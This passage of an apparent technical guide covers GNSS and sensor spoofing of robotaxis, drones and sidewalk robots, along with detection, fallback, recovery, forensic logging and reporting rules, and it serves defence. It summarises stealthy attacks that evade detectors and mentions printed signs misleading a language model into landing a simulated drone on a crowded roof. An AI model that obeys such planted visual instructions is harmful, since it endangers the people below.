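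Some detectors set their thresholds from the largest error in normal driving. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) does this with recordings from a Honda research car and simulated attacks. This should keep false alarms rare on roads like those in the recordings. But an attacker can keep the error just below that maximum, and taller buildings may push the error above it without any attack.

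Results are much worse when the attacker optimises the attack to avoid detection. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, simulated a drone flying to a destination while avoiding other aircraft. A search program looked for false GNSS positions that did the most harm while triggering the fewest residual alarms. Without an attack, the drone completed about 98% of its missions.

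| False GNSS positions | Missions completed | Flights in which neural-network detectors raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Error that rises and falls in a regular wave | About 59% | Nearly 100% |
| Simple added error | About 45% | 30–40% |
| Error optimised to avoid residual alarms | 28–29% | 10–15% |

The optimised attacks also raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. Cumulative and single residual tests did little better than chance at distinguishing these attacks from normal flight. The false positions changed with the drone's situation, so they may not have produced the steady shift that a cumulative test needs. The results are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack, because the search program could run the drone's own navigation software repeatedly, which an outsider usually cannot do, and the attack altered numbers in a simulation without any radio signal.

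ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, made a fairer comparison between detectors by setting them all to the same false-alarm rate of 1%. Their attacker altered messages on a simulated car's internal network, which is hacking, but the detectors faced the same problem of recognising false sensor data. The attacker learned what normal data looked like from recordings and then added a false sideways position gradually enough for the Kalman filter to absorb it. The car moved up to 1.25 metres off course and spent more than nine seconds outside its lane.

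During this attack, the five learned detectors and a residual test each raised an alarm at most 2.4% of the time. The reported alarm rates against conventional attacks were between 66% and 100%. Keeping a detector's design secret would not have helped, because the attacker had no information about the detectors. A fleet buyer should ask for results against an attack designed to look normal, along with the false-alarm rate.

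### Cross-checks between robots

Robots that work near each other can also compare their GNSS positions. A single transmitter that sends the same false signals to several robots makes them all calculate almost the same position. If two robots stand 20 metres apart but GNSS places them at the same spot, the signals are almost certainly false. With the GNSS errors from the earlier example, the robots would have to be at least 11 metres apart for the mismatch to exceed a one-in-a-million threshold. They also need another way to measure the distance between them, such as a short-range radio.

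An attacker can evade a check that compares robots' relative positions by shifting every robot's GNSS position by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) explains that such a shift is undetectable this way because it leaves the distances between drones unchanged. The whole group can recover if some of the drones have an independent source of absolute position.

A published attack called GNSS-WASP comes close to such a shift by using a separate transmitter for each satellite, a few kilometres from the swarm. In Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, the defence relies on how near those transmitters are. A real satellite is so far away that its signal arrives as an almost flat wave. The wave from a nearby transmitter is curved, so it travels slightly farther to reach drones at the edge of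 the swarm:

extra distance = *q*² / (2 × *d*)

where *q* is a drone's distance from the centre and *d* is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the difference is 20 centimetres. The attacker can delay a transmitter's signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

Park and Yoo simulated 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide. They allowed one false alarm in 512 ten-second windows, or about one every 85 minutes. With the transmitters 5 kilometres away, the test detected the attack in 13% to 60% of windows when the swarm flew straight. When the formation turned and its receivers measured the signals' frequency shifts precisely, the test detected the attack in every window. An existing check on the distances between drones detected the attack in at most 5% of windows.

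The test also remained effective against an attacker who knew how it worked. Rearranging the transmitters could weaken the evidence by at most 1.8% against 16 drones, but by 8% to 42% against four. Shifting the false position slowly didn't help the attacker much, because the curve depends on the transmitter's distance and not on how far the position has moved. With the false-alarm rate set to about one an hour, the test detected a drift of 1 metre per second within a minute in at least 96% of cases. Moving the transmitters farther away was more effective. In straight flight, the test detected spoofing in fewer than half of the windows once the transmitters were about 3 to 6 kilometres away, depending on satellite positions.

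Errors that persisted over time were a more serious problem. When the receivers' errors lasted two seconds or longer, the false-alarm rate rose from the planned 0.2% to between 88% and 100%. Park and Yoo could correct this if they knew how long the errors lasted, but the corrected test caught at most 12% of attacks in straight flight. When they assumed that errors lasted twice as long as they did, false alarms occurred in 27% to 61% of windows in the worst conditions.

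Few delivery fleets could use this test without changes, because their drones usually fly alone rather than in a formation of known shape. The simpler check, which looks for robots that report the same position, is more practical, for example where several sidewalk robots wait outside the same restaurant. It works only against attacks that use one transmitter, but these are also the cheapest. The robots would have to authenticate the messages they exchange, because a forged message could otherwise set off a false alarm.

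## What the robot should do after an alarm

After an alarm, the robot needs a safe fallback state in which it stops or limits its operation and does not depend on the suspect data. Stopping is often the best choice, but it can be dangerous in a traffic lane, and a drone has to keep flying until it lands.

### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

1. Exclude the suspect sensor. This costs little if other sensors measure the same thing.
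2. Slow down, so that the robot has more time to react to anything it detects late.
3. Continue on the remaining sensors, but only as far as a safe place to wait.
4. Call a remote operator.
5. Stop, preferably out of other people's way.
6. Land, if the robot is a drone.

A robot can combine these steps or skip some of them. After excluding a sensor, it should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance *d* that its other sensors cover reliably:

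*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*) ≤ *d*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car that can rely on its cameras up to 40 metres can drive at 64 km/h. If the reliable distance falls to 20 metres, the limit is 43 km/h.

If the alarm does not identify the false sensor, the robot can account for several possible states at once. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a method that assumes a maximum number of false sensors, checks every combination of sensors that could be intact, and lists the states that fit the data. A controller could then allow only movements that are safe in all of those states. For example, if a robot might be either one or three metres from a kerb, it can move half a metre towards the kerb but not two.

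### How the right choice depends on the place

| Situation | First response | If the doubt remains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot on a pavement | Exclude the sensor and slow down | Stop at the edge and call an operator | Blocking pedestrians and wheelchair users |
| The same robot in a crossing | Leave the road by the nearest clear kerb | Call an operator while moving | Standing in a traffic lane |
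| Robotaxi on a fast road | Slow gradually and stay in lane | Stop on the shoulder or beyond the next exit | A collision from behind |
| Drone in the air | Exclude the sensor and hold height | Fly to a prepared landing area, or land below | Landing on people or near the attacker |

A sidewalk robot moving at 4 mph in the middle of a 10-metre-wide road is less than three seconds from either kerb, so it should stop in the road only if something blocks its way. The robot can wait at the kerb if the alarm sounds before it starts to cross.

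A drone can hover only if it can still measure its height and tilt, and without a position sensor it drifts with the wind. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn in *SpecGuard* that a drone that lands may come down somewhere dangerous or fall into the attacker's hands. A thief could therefore set off an alarm to bring a delivery drone down.

Prepared landing areas reduce this risk, but someone has to choose them before the flight, and a recovery system can fail if one has since become unsafe. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model choose an empty roof from the camera image. Attackers could mislead the model with printed signs, which have already directed a simulated drone to a crowded roof. The proposal includes a separate check on whether the chosen place is safe and reachable, but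 the researchers had not yet built it.

### How far dead reckoning can take a robot

A robot without a trusted position can continue by dead reckoning, but only for a limited distance or time. If its wheel encoders have an error of 2%, its estimated position is wrong by

0.02 × 100 metres = 2 metres

after 100 metres. An accelerometer with a constant error *b* produces a position error of

½ × *b* × *t*²

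With an uncorrected error of 0.05 metres per second squared, that is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after 60 seconds.

If the robot can tolerate half a metre of error, it can travel 25 metres using its wheel encoders but can rely on this accelerometer for only 4.5 seconds. A parked robot can wait without losing track of its position because its wheel encoders show that it has not moved, but if a hovering drone relies on its accelerometer, its position estimate becomes less certain every second.

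For a sidewalk robot in a crossing, these limits are generous, because 2% of the last five metres is only 10 centimetres. They are much tighter for a robotaxi. A car braking gently from 70 mph, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 16 seconds and 245 metres to stop. In that time, the same accelerometer error in the sideways direction would grow into a position error of 6 metres, more than the width of a lane. The car therefore needs a camera or lidar that can still detect the lane.

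Attackers can also target the sensors used for dead reckoning. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that attacks on a robot's own motion sensors are most serious when satellite positioning is unavailable. An attacker could jam GNSS to force a robot to rely on its inertial sensors and then disturb those with sound, though the second step would require being very close to the robot.

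### Rebuilding a trustworthy position

A model-based recovery method replaces the suspect reading with a prediction of how the robot should have moved, given its commands. In one of Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' examples, false GNSS data make a drone seem higher than it is, so it descends. After detecting the mismatch, the drone switches to a recovery controller, which uses a predicted altitude to return it to a safe height. The prediction becomes less accurate over time, for instance because of wind.

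The other approach is to return to a stored state from before the attack. This matters most with a slow drift, because the robot's position estimate is already wrong when the alarm sounds. In the earlier example, a drift of 0.5 metres per second produced a 12-metre error in the 24 seconds before the cumulative test detected it. A sidewalk robot travels about 43 metres in that time. If it discards the position estimates from those 24 seconds and recalculates its movement from wheel data, the error falls to about 0.9 metres. The stored state must predate the attack, so DeLorean, the system in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, first calculates the longest time an attack could remain undetected.

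DeLorean also identifies which sensors are giving false readings and keeps using the others. The researchers tested an older method, which discards every sensor, on a drone with false readings from two of its five sensors. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, and after a second attack it landed 15 metres from its target. Excluding too many sensors can therefore itself cause an accident.

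### What the recovery experiments achieved

SpecGuard gives its recovery controller the same rules as the normal flight software, such as a minimum altitude and a safe distance from obstacles. The controller learns in simulation, where it gets a higher reward the more closely it follows the rules.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone controller that needs no separate alarm. During training, one neural network uses information about which sensor is false to produce a reliable summary of the drone's state. A second network then learns to produce nearly the same summary from recent sensor readings alone.

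| System and test | Missions completed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| DeLorean: four real and two simulated vehicles, several false sensors | 93% | No obstacles; no attack at the start |
| SpecGuard: simulated drone and rover | 92% with obvious attacks, 90% with gradual ones | One false sensor, which other software has identified |
| SpecGuard: real drone and rover, 20 missions each | 90% for the drone, 100% for the rover | As above |
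| ARMOR: simulated drone, familiar types of attack | 83–94%, depending on the sensor; 81% with gradual GPS attacks | Similar attacks in training |
| ARMOR: simulated drone, unfamiliar types of attack | 50–70% | Training on attacks against only one sensor |

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeLorean completed 93% of missions in its own study but only about 46% in SpecGuard's simulations, which included obstacles. In those simulations, 81% of DeLorean's failed recoveries ended in a collision, while SpecGuard had no collisions even when it failed to complete a mission. SpecGuard also had no crashes in 20 missions with each real vehicle, but by the 3/*n* rule, that is compatible with a crash rate of up to 15%.

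SpecGuard and ARMOR count a mission as successful if the vehicle ends within 5 metres of its goal. An error of that size may be acceptable for a drone over a field, but it could leave a sidewalk robot in the road. Both papers also add the sensor errors in software or simulation instead of attacking the sensors with sound or radio signals. The results are good evidence that a controller can cope with false sensor readings, but weaker evidence that a delivery robot would recover on a street.

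Two 2026 papers describe other ways to get a trusted position. In simulations for *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, a slow attack moved drones up to 3.6 metres from their reported positions. An independent position source reduced the error to 0.45 metres, and measuring only the distance to neighbouring drones reduced it to 0.56 metres. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* describes a vehicle that turns on the spot to find its route again and, if that fails, uses stored "breadcrumbs" to find its way back. Drift in its camera-based position estimate was one cause of failure.

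### What a remote operator can add

An operator who sees a shop front in the camera image can often tell that the robot's reported position is wrong, but only if the robot sends the image itself and identifies the suspect sensor. An operator who sees only a reconstructed map may be relying on the same false data as the robot.

Operators also make mistakes. According to GRASP Lab, after an operator's decision led a Coco robot to crash through a bus shelter, Coco told its staff never to steer through one, even if the way looks clear. Serve Robotics instead changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. A rule tied to the map works even if the robot's obstacle sensors fail, as long as the robot knows roughly where it is.

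Many alarms at once could overwhelm the operators. If interference stopped 200 robotaxis and each case took three minutes, the last cars would wait six minutes for help, even if all of Waymo's roughly 70 assistants on duty were free at the start. Real delays can be much longer. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman waited behind two motionless Waymo cars for 50 minutes before calling the police.

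### Can anyone halt a fleet with false alarms?

If a robot stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can halt it by causing a disagreement, which is easier than steering it somewhere. People already immobilise robotaxis without any electronics. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel did so in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the cars' hoods.

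A man in Denver has been blocking Waymo cars with his own car, trapping them with cones and throwing eggs at them. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 incidents since September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office initially saw no crime because there was no damage, then said it was looking for a legal way to stop him. Operators therefore cannot count on prosecution to deter people.

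A stop can also harm people. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless in a Waymo car during an act of vandalism. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars that had run out of charge blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. A false signal that stopped many cars at once could block traffic in the same way.

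Making robots less willing to stop also creates risks. A car that ignored cones would be harder to trap but could drive into roadworks. A passenger told ABC7 Los Angeles that his car went through the cones on Highway 101 and then sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after three cars entered an active construction closure on the same highway. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

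Operators have several better options:

- The robot can wait for a second sign of trouble before it stops. One extra second costs a sidewalk robot less than two metres of travel, but a car at 70 mph covers 31 metres.
- Separate software can check the alarm. DeLorean's diagnosis reduced needless recoveries to about a quarter of the number with three other methods, though it can also be wrong.
- The robot can drive to a safe waiting place, which keeps the road clear but requires sensors it can still trust.
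- A passenger in danger can ask an operator to move the car, which requires staff who answer quickly and can recognise the danger.

The objection is weakest for attacks on a single robot at close range, since anyone near enough to flood its lidar could usually just stand in its way. It is much stronger for GNSS attacks, because one hidden transmitter can reach every robot in a district. If the only alarm is for GNSS, a robot should therefore exclude GNSS and continue on its other sensors, stopping only if they are not good enough. Attackers can also exploit a robot's caution without causing an alarm. Zhang and colleagues' *SoK* cites research on placing ordinary objects so that a car's planning software brakes or detours unnecessarily.

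### Testing the fallback

The simplest way to test a fallback controller is to trigger a false alarm while every sensor is working. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman used false alarms to activate SpecGuard's recovery controller in 500 simulated missions. The controller broke none of the mission rules, so it did not itself endanger the drone, at least in simulation.

An operator can test the robot's response on a closed course by triggering alarms when it is on a pavement, halfway across a road or moving at full speed and, for drones, during take-off and landing. The testers should record where the robot stops, how long it takes to stop and how far its estimated position has drifted. Harder tests would delay the alarm, so that recovery starts from a wrong position, or cut the connection to the remote operator. Fleet operators also need to test what happens when many robots raise an alarm together.

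The test should last as long as a real interruption might. SpecGuard's missions with real vehicles took one to three minutes, but a delivery robot may have to wait much longer for help.

### When to trust a sensor again

The end of an alarm doesn't prove that the attack has ended, because the false signal may simply have become harder to detect. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues list the return to normal control among the problems they still have to solve. A cautious rule would require four things:

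1. The sensor agrees with a reference that it has not influenced.
2. The agreement lasts longer than the detector needs to notice a slow drift. In the earlier example, the cumulative test needed about 150 seconds for a drift of 0.25 metres per second.
3. The robot resets its position estimate from trusted sensors, so that no error from the attack remains.
4. After repeated alarms, a person examines the robot and its saved data before it returns to service.

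The reference must also be accurate enough to reveal a false GNSS position. After 60 seconds on the accelerometer in the example, a drone's estimated position could be 90 metres off, so a GNSS position 50 metres from the truth might seem consistent with it. Before comparing the two, the drone needs a fresh position from another source, such as a camera image matched to a map.

*Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (Huisman, 2025) shows how the reset can work in cars that follow each other automatically. Several equivalent controllers use different sets of sensors, and a majority vote selects a healthy one. When the attack on a sensor stops, the system copies a healthy controller's state into the affected one. LASE-AD, the method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, continuously estimates whether each sensor's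 data is false and probes further when the estimate is uncertain. The paper reports tests only on a simulated pole balancing on a cart.

An attacker can exploit a strict rule by sending a short false signal every few minutes, which keeps a genuine sensor switched off. A lenient rule lets the false signal back in. The strict rule is better for a sidewalk robot that can finish its route without GNSS, using cameras and a map. A drone with no other position source should use the time it has left to land.

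Operators face the same decision for whole fleets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November halt was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to stop freeway rides in California over safety problems. Before lifting such a restriction, an operator should recreate the situation that caused it, along with variations the engineers did not use when developing the fix.

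## Establishing that a spoofing incident took place

Most spoofing alarms in a working fleet will be false, even with a good detector. Suppose 1,000 robots work ten hours a day and each raises one false alarm every 28 hours, as in the earlier example. The operator receives about 360 false alarms a day, or 10,700 a month. If one real attack occurs each month and the detector never misses, about one alarm in 10,700 is real.

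Each new piece of evidence changes these odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in an attack / chance of the evidence without one)

If two robots are waiting outside the same restaurant, the second has about a 1 in 1,680 chance of raising a false alarm in any given minute. If an attack would certainly affect both robots, two alarms in the same minute raise the probability of an attack to about 14%. If the raw signals also show a feature that appears in every attack but in only 1% of false alarms, the probability rises to 94%.

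This calculation treats the two robots' false alarms as independent. A glass tower or a solar storm can disturb both robots at once, so investigators have to rule out such shared causes before they count the second alarm as evidence of spoofing.

### A procedure for triage

1. Preserve the data. The robot should copy its recent sensor data to protected storage as soon as the alarm sounds, because a restart or a repair could erase them.
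2. Look for nearby robots with the same error. One GNSS transmitter can affect every receiver in range, while a laser usually affects a single robot.
3. Rule out natural causes, using weather and space-weather records, the robot's service history and earlier alarms at the same spot.
4. Examine the raw signals for features that ordinary faults do not produce.
5. Grade the event.

Software can do the first three steps for every alarm, so that people only have to examine the few that remain unexplained. There seems to be no agreed grading scale for ground robots. An operator could use this one:

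| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Sensors contradict each other and the quick checks find no ordinary cause | The GNSS position jumps 40 metres on a street with no history of errors |
| Probable | The raw data contain a pattern that fits spoofing and none of the look-alikes | All the satellite signals arrive from one direction |
| Confirmed | The same, plus evidence from outside the robot | Someone finds the transmitter, or an independent receiver recorded the same false signals |

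Two more labels are necessary: "explained" for events with a known ordinary cause, and "undetermined" for events with too little data. If the robot has overwritten its raw data, the event is "undetermined". Recording it as a sensor fault would make attacks look rarer than they are.

### Ordinary causes that resemble spoofing

| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Signals reflected by buildings | Errors recur at the same places | Compare earlier trips; GPS satellites return to the same positions about four minutes earlier each day |
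| Solar storm | Errors across a whole region, often for hours | Compare two satellite frequencies |
| Glare | The camera fails when it faces the sun or headlights | Calculate the sun's position and repeat the trip at the same time of day |
| Glass | Lidar and camera miss a wall or report a reflection | Visit the site; test with ultrasound |
| Another lidar | Scattered false points while another vehicle is in view | Check which vehicles were nearby |
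| Calibration fault | One robot has the same error everywhere | Check service records and test on a known course |

A familiar pattern makes an ordinary cause more likely but does not prove it, because an attacker can choose a street with frequent reflections or wait for low sun.

Solar storms can cause position errors as large as those from many attacks. ScienceAlert's *A Solar Storm Caused GPS Chaos Across The US* describes a 2026 paper in Geophysical Research Letters by Endawoke Yizengaw and colleagues on the storm of November 2025. They combined images from aurora cameras with data from a network of GNSS receivers on the ground. The storm made the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, so uneven that satellite signals fluctuated rapidly. The disturbance stretched almost from coast to coast, and in some regions the horizontal error exceeded 10 metres.

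A GPS error from a solar storm is more likely to cause false alarms than to crash a self-driving car that also matches lidar or camera data to a map, because the car has another source of position. The headline of Gizmodo's *A Solar Superstorm Caused a GPS Glitch* says the error was bad enough to crash self-driving cars, but the researchers measured errors at receivers, not their effects on cars. The earlier example used an alarm distance of 4.8 metres, so an error of 10 metres could set off alarms in many cities at once. Machines that rely on GPS alone are more exposed. According to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*, farmers reported that their tractors veered 10 to 20 metres off course during the 2024 storms.

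A receiver that uses two frequencies can help separate a storm from an attack. GPS satellites transmit on L1, at about 1,575 megahertz, and L2, at about 1,228. The ionosphere delays the lower frequency more:

delay on L2 / delay on L1 = (1,575 / 1,228)² ≈ 1.65

If the ionosphere adds 10 metres to a distance measured on L1, it adds about 16.5 metres on L2, a ratio of about 1.65. A spoofer that imitates only L1 leaves L2 unchanged, and one that shifts both by the same amount produces a ratio of 1. A clear mismatch with the natural ratio is good evidence that a storm did not cause the error, but a match does not rule out spoofing, because a careful attacker could copy the ratio.

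In *Severe Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors During the Recent Major Storms*, Younas, Nishimura and colleagues applied a similar test to rapid signal fluctuations. Radio interference generally affects L1 more than L2. On 21 January 2026, the fluctuations were about 1.3 times as strong on L2 as on L1, which suggested that the ionosphere caused them. They also found about 30 disturbances on days without a solar storm, so a calm space-weather report does not rule out a natural cause.

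### The Chicago bus-shelter crashes

The two crashes of March 2026 show how much an ordinary accident can look like an attack. They happened within two days of each other, and Serve said three sensors had failed at once. According to Popular Science, video showed Serve's robot driving almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering.

Clean glass is a much more likely explanation. GRASP Lab reports that it was cloudy and about 2°C at the time of both crashes. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, and that rain can make it transparent again. Clean glass could affect both companies' robots in the same week.

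The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) records that all three of Serve's sensor systems failed to detect the glass. "Failed" could describe a broken sensor, which leaves error codes or gaps in the data; a working sensor that misses glass, which leaves normal data with no wall in them; or a spoofed sensor, which may leave extra or altered echoes. Investigators need the sensor data to tell these cases apart. An ultrasonic echo from a place where lidar detected nothing would point to glass, because glass reflects sound.

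Undetected glass explains why the Serve robot did not stop, but not why it turned. Its planning log should show whether the software chose a path through what looked like open space or swerved to avoid something. Investigators also need to confirm the date of the crash before searching other robots' logs, because a search of the wrong day would find nothing. Popular Science gives the date as 23 March, while GRASP Lab and the database give it as 22 March.

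### What to record for each sensor

| Source | Data to keep | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS | Distance, carrier phase, strength and message for each satellite and frequency; receiver clock error; short samples of the radio signal | Replayed signals, an overpowering transmitter, a storm |
| Lidar | Time and strength of every echo; firing times; the full signal where available | Flooding, echoes with the wrong fingerprint |
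| Camera | Unprocessed images and exposure settings | Glare, projected light, altered objects |
| Radar | The signal before software turns it into a list of targets | Distance and speed that contradict each other |
| Ultrasound | Timing and shape of every echo | False echoes on a fixed schedule |
| Inertial sensors | Unfiltered readings at the full rate; temperature | Vibration caused by sound |
| Rest of the robot | Wheel counts, residuals, motor commands, software version, operator's actions | How the error changed the robot's movement |

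A log of calculated positions might place a robot 12 metres too far east, but reflected signals, a replay attack or an ionospheric storm can all produce that error. If a building reflected the signals, the distances measured to some satellites are probably inconsistent with the rest. In a replay attack, the distances are consistent with each other, but the receiver's clock error jumps. An ionospheric storm adds more to the distances measured on L2 than to those on L1. The receiver has all these details when it calculates a position, but they are lost if the robot saves only the result.

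An object-list entry such as "car, 20 metres ahead" looks the same whether the lidar detected a real car or an attacker's pulses, so the list alone cannot establish spoofing. It is still worth keeping because it shows what the planning software responded to.

### Storage and clocks

Twelve two-megapixel cameras that each take 30 images a second produce about one gigabyte of uncompressed data per second, or nearly 40 terabytes in a ten-hour day. Detailed GNSS measurements of 40 signals, taken ten times a second at 50 bytes each, need less than one gigabyte for the same ten hours.

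A robot can therefore keep GNSS, inertial and wheel data for weeks, and hold camera and lidar data in a buffer that overwrites itself until an alarm sounds. The buffer must cover more time than the detector takes to raise the alarm. A slow drift can go undetected for 24 to 150 seconds, as in the earlier example, so a 20-second buffer would miss its start. Compressed video takes up less space but may lose faint stripes or spots of light, so one compromise is to keep several minutes of compressed video and only the last few seconds uncompressed.

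Uploading one minute of uncompressed video for each of 360 daily alarms would mean sending about 23 terabytes a day. This is impractical, so the data should stay on the robot until the first checks are complete.

Many robots set their clocks by GNSS, so a spoofer can falsify the time in their logs as well as their position. A robot should therefore also keep a simple counter that no outside signal can adjust, and regularly record how it compares with GNSS time and network time so that investigators can correct for drift. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day. A car at 30 mph travels 23 metres in that time, so an uncorrected log could place it on the wrong side of a junction when the false signal began.

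### Chain of custody and privacy

Chain of custody is a record of who has held the evidence and what they did with it. When the robot saves the data, it can calculate a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator should keep the original file untouched and work on copies. It should also send the hash to an outside party at once, because a company may prefer to blame an attacker for a crash that its own software caused.

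Other people may also want to change the evidence. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), by the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises comments from a vehicle-technology group at the engineering association IEEE. The group warned that outsiders could delete or copy crash data through a car's diagnostic port. It wants encrypted keys to control access, under a standard called IEEE 1616.1, but such keys protect only the stored data.

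Street video records faces, number plates and people's front doors, and a delivery robot's position log can reveal customers' addresses. Blurring faces protects bystanders but might remove part of a projected pattern. An operator can keep the original under restricted access, share a blurred copy, and delete both after a fixed period if the event had an ordinary cause. Carmakers have related concerns about recorder and reporting rules. Their American trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA that new UN rules for automated driving may put privacy and confidential business information at risk.

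### Whether required recorders keep enough

An event data recorder (EDR) records a car's movements around the time of a crash, and a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the driving software did.

| Recorder | Main contents | Recording period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American EDR | Speed, braking, throttle | 20 seconds before a crash, ten times a second | Phase-in from September 2028; most manufacturers must comply fully by September 2031 |
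| SAE data logger | Data specific to automated driving | 5 seconds before an event | Industry standard from 2021 |
| UN DSSAD | Timed events, vehicle movements, sensor information, camera images | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a trigger, in an April 2026 draft | Regulation awaiting adoption |

The American rule replaces an older requirement to record five seconds of data at two readings a second, and applies only to vehicles that have an event data recorder (EDR). It gives investigators a better record of how a car moved but no raw sensor data. A robotaxi that brakes for a nonexistent car, or drives to the wrong street without hitting anything, would not normally trigger the recorder. The UN's EDR rule, published on EUR-Lex, excludes audio and video from event data.

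Experts disagree about how long a recording should be. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) says there is no evidence that recording more than five seconds would change a crash analysis. A 2022 NHTSA study found that five seconds often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road. NHTSA's position is better supported, and even 20 seconds is too short to capture a slow GNSS drift.

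The UN recorder would be more useful because investigators could use its entries to find suspicious stops that did not end in a crash. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require this recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), in every automated vehicle they cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary from a database of vehicle rules, says that it must record and timestamp events such as fallback responses. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules also call for protection against unauthorised access and manipulation.

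*DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Chen, 2026) explains that regulators expect to store mainly camera images because of the volume of data. The images are meant to help investigators reconstruct the scene, not to reproduce everything the driving software received, and the necessary resolution was still under debate in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs notes that delegates amended the recording specifications before the final vote, so manufacturers should check the seven-second figure in its *ADS* (2026) against the final text.

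The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States takes part through a separate agreement, under which each country decides through its own procedures how much of the parallel technical regulation to adopt (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

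Neither the American EDR rule nor the published outlines of the UN rules call for satellite-by-satellite measurements or raw lidar signals. Both sets of rules also apply only to motor vehicles, not to sidewalk robots or drones. Operators that want to be able to investigate spoofing will have to keep the necessary data voluntarily or require it in supplier contracts.

### Finding out who did it

Investigators may confirm that a signal was false without learning who sent it. If several robots pass a hidden GNSS transmitter, the signal strength they record should peak near it, though buildings can distort the pattern. Comparing when the signal reached each robot could locate the transmitter more precisely, but only if the robots' clocks agree to well under a microsecond. Even then, a search may find only an unattended device or a parked car.

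Mirrors, stickers and printed signs are better evidence because someone can photograph and collect them. The operator has to send a person quickly, before the attacker or a street cleaner removes the object. Nearby security cameras may show who put it there.

Which devices a signal affects can help show intent. A signal that affects every phone and car in a district may come from a military transmitter that was not aimed at delivery robots, whereas one that follows a single robot across several streets suggests that someone targeted that robot. Investigators should grade attribution separately from whether an attack occurred, so that they can record a confirmed attack by an unknown person.

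Serve Robotics does not call the police or try to identify people who kick or deface its robots unless the situation is dangerous, according to Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026). Its chief executive said such problems occur in less than 1% of 100,000 trips. The policy makes sense for graffiti, but suspected spoofing needs a different one, because an attacker may leave with the transmitter within minutes and could use it on another robot the next day.

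## Reporting duties for operators of road vehicles, delivery robots and drones

An operator that suspects spoofing may have to report the event within days, before investigators can confirm the cause. Most reporting rules in force in December 2026 apply when an event has a particular outcome, such as a collision or an injury, whatever the cause. A smaller group, mostly European, applies when a digital system is compromised.

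Three invented events show how the rules differ:

- A sidewalk robot follows false satellite positions onto the next street. It hits nothing, and staff collect it.
- A robotaxi brakes hard for a car that exists only in its lidar data. The passenger hits the seat in front and goes to hospital, but the robotaxi touches nothing.
- A delivery drone loses its position and lands in a private garden, where it breaks $200 worth of plant pots.

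In each case the operator has good evidence of a false signal and no sign that anyone entered a computer system.

### The American crash-reporting order

Robotaxi companies in the United States report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's notice about renewing the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The list includes Waymo, Tesla and Zoox but not Starship, Serve Robotics or Coco. The order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it probably wouldn't apply to a sidewalk robot even if the robot's maker were on the list.

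A "crash" needs a physical impact with another road user or with property, and the impact must cause damage, injury or death, or allegedly do so. The company has to report the crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it or during it. There are two deadlines:

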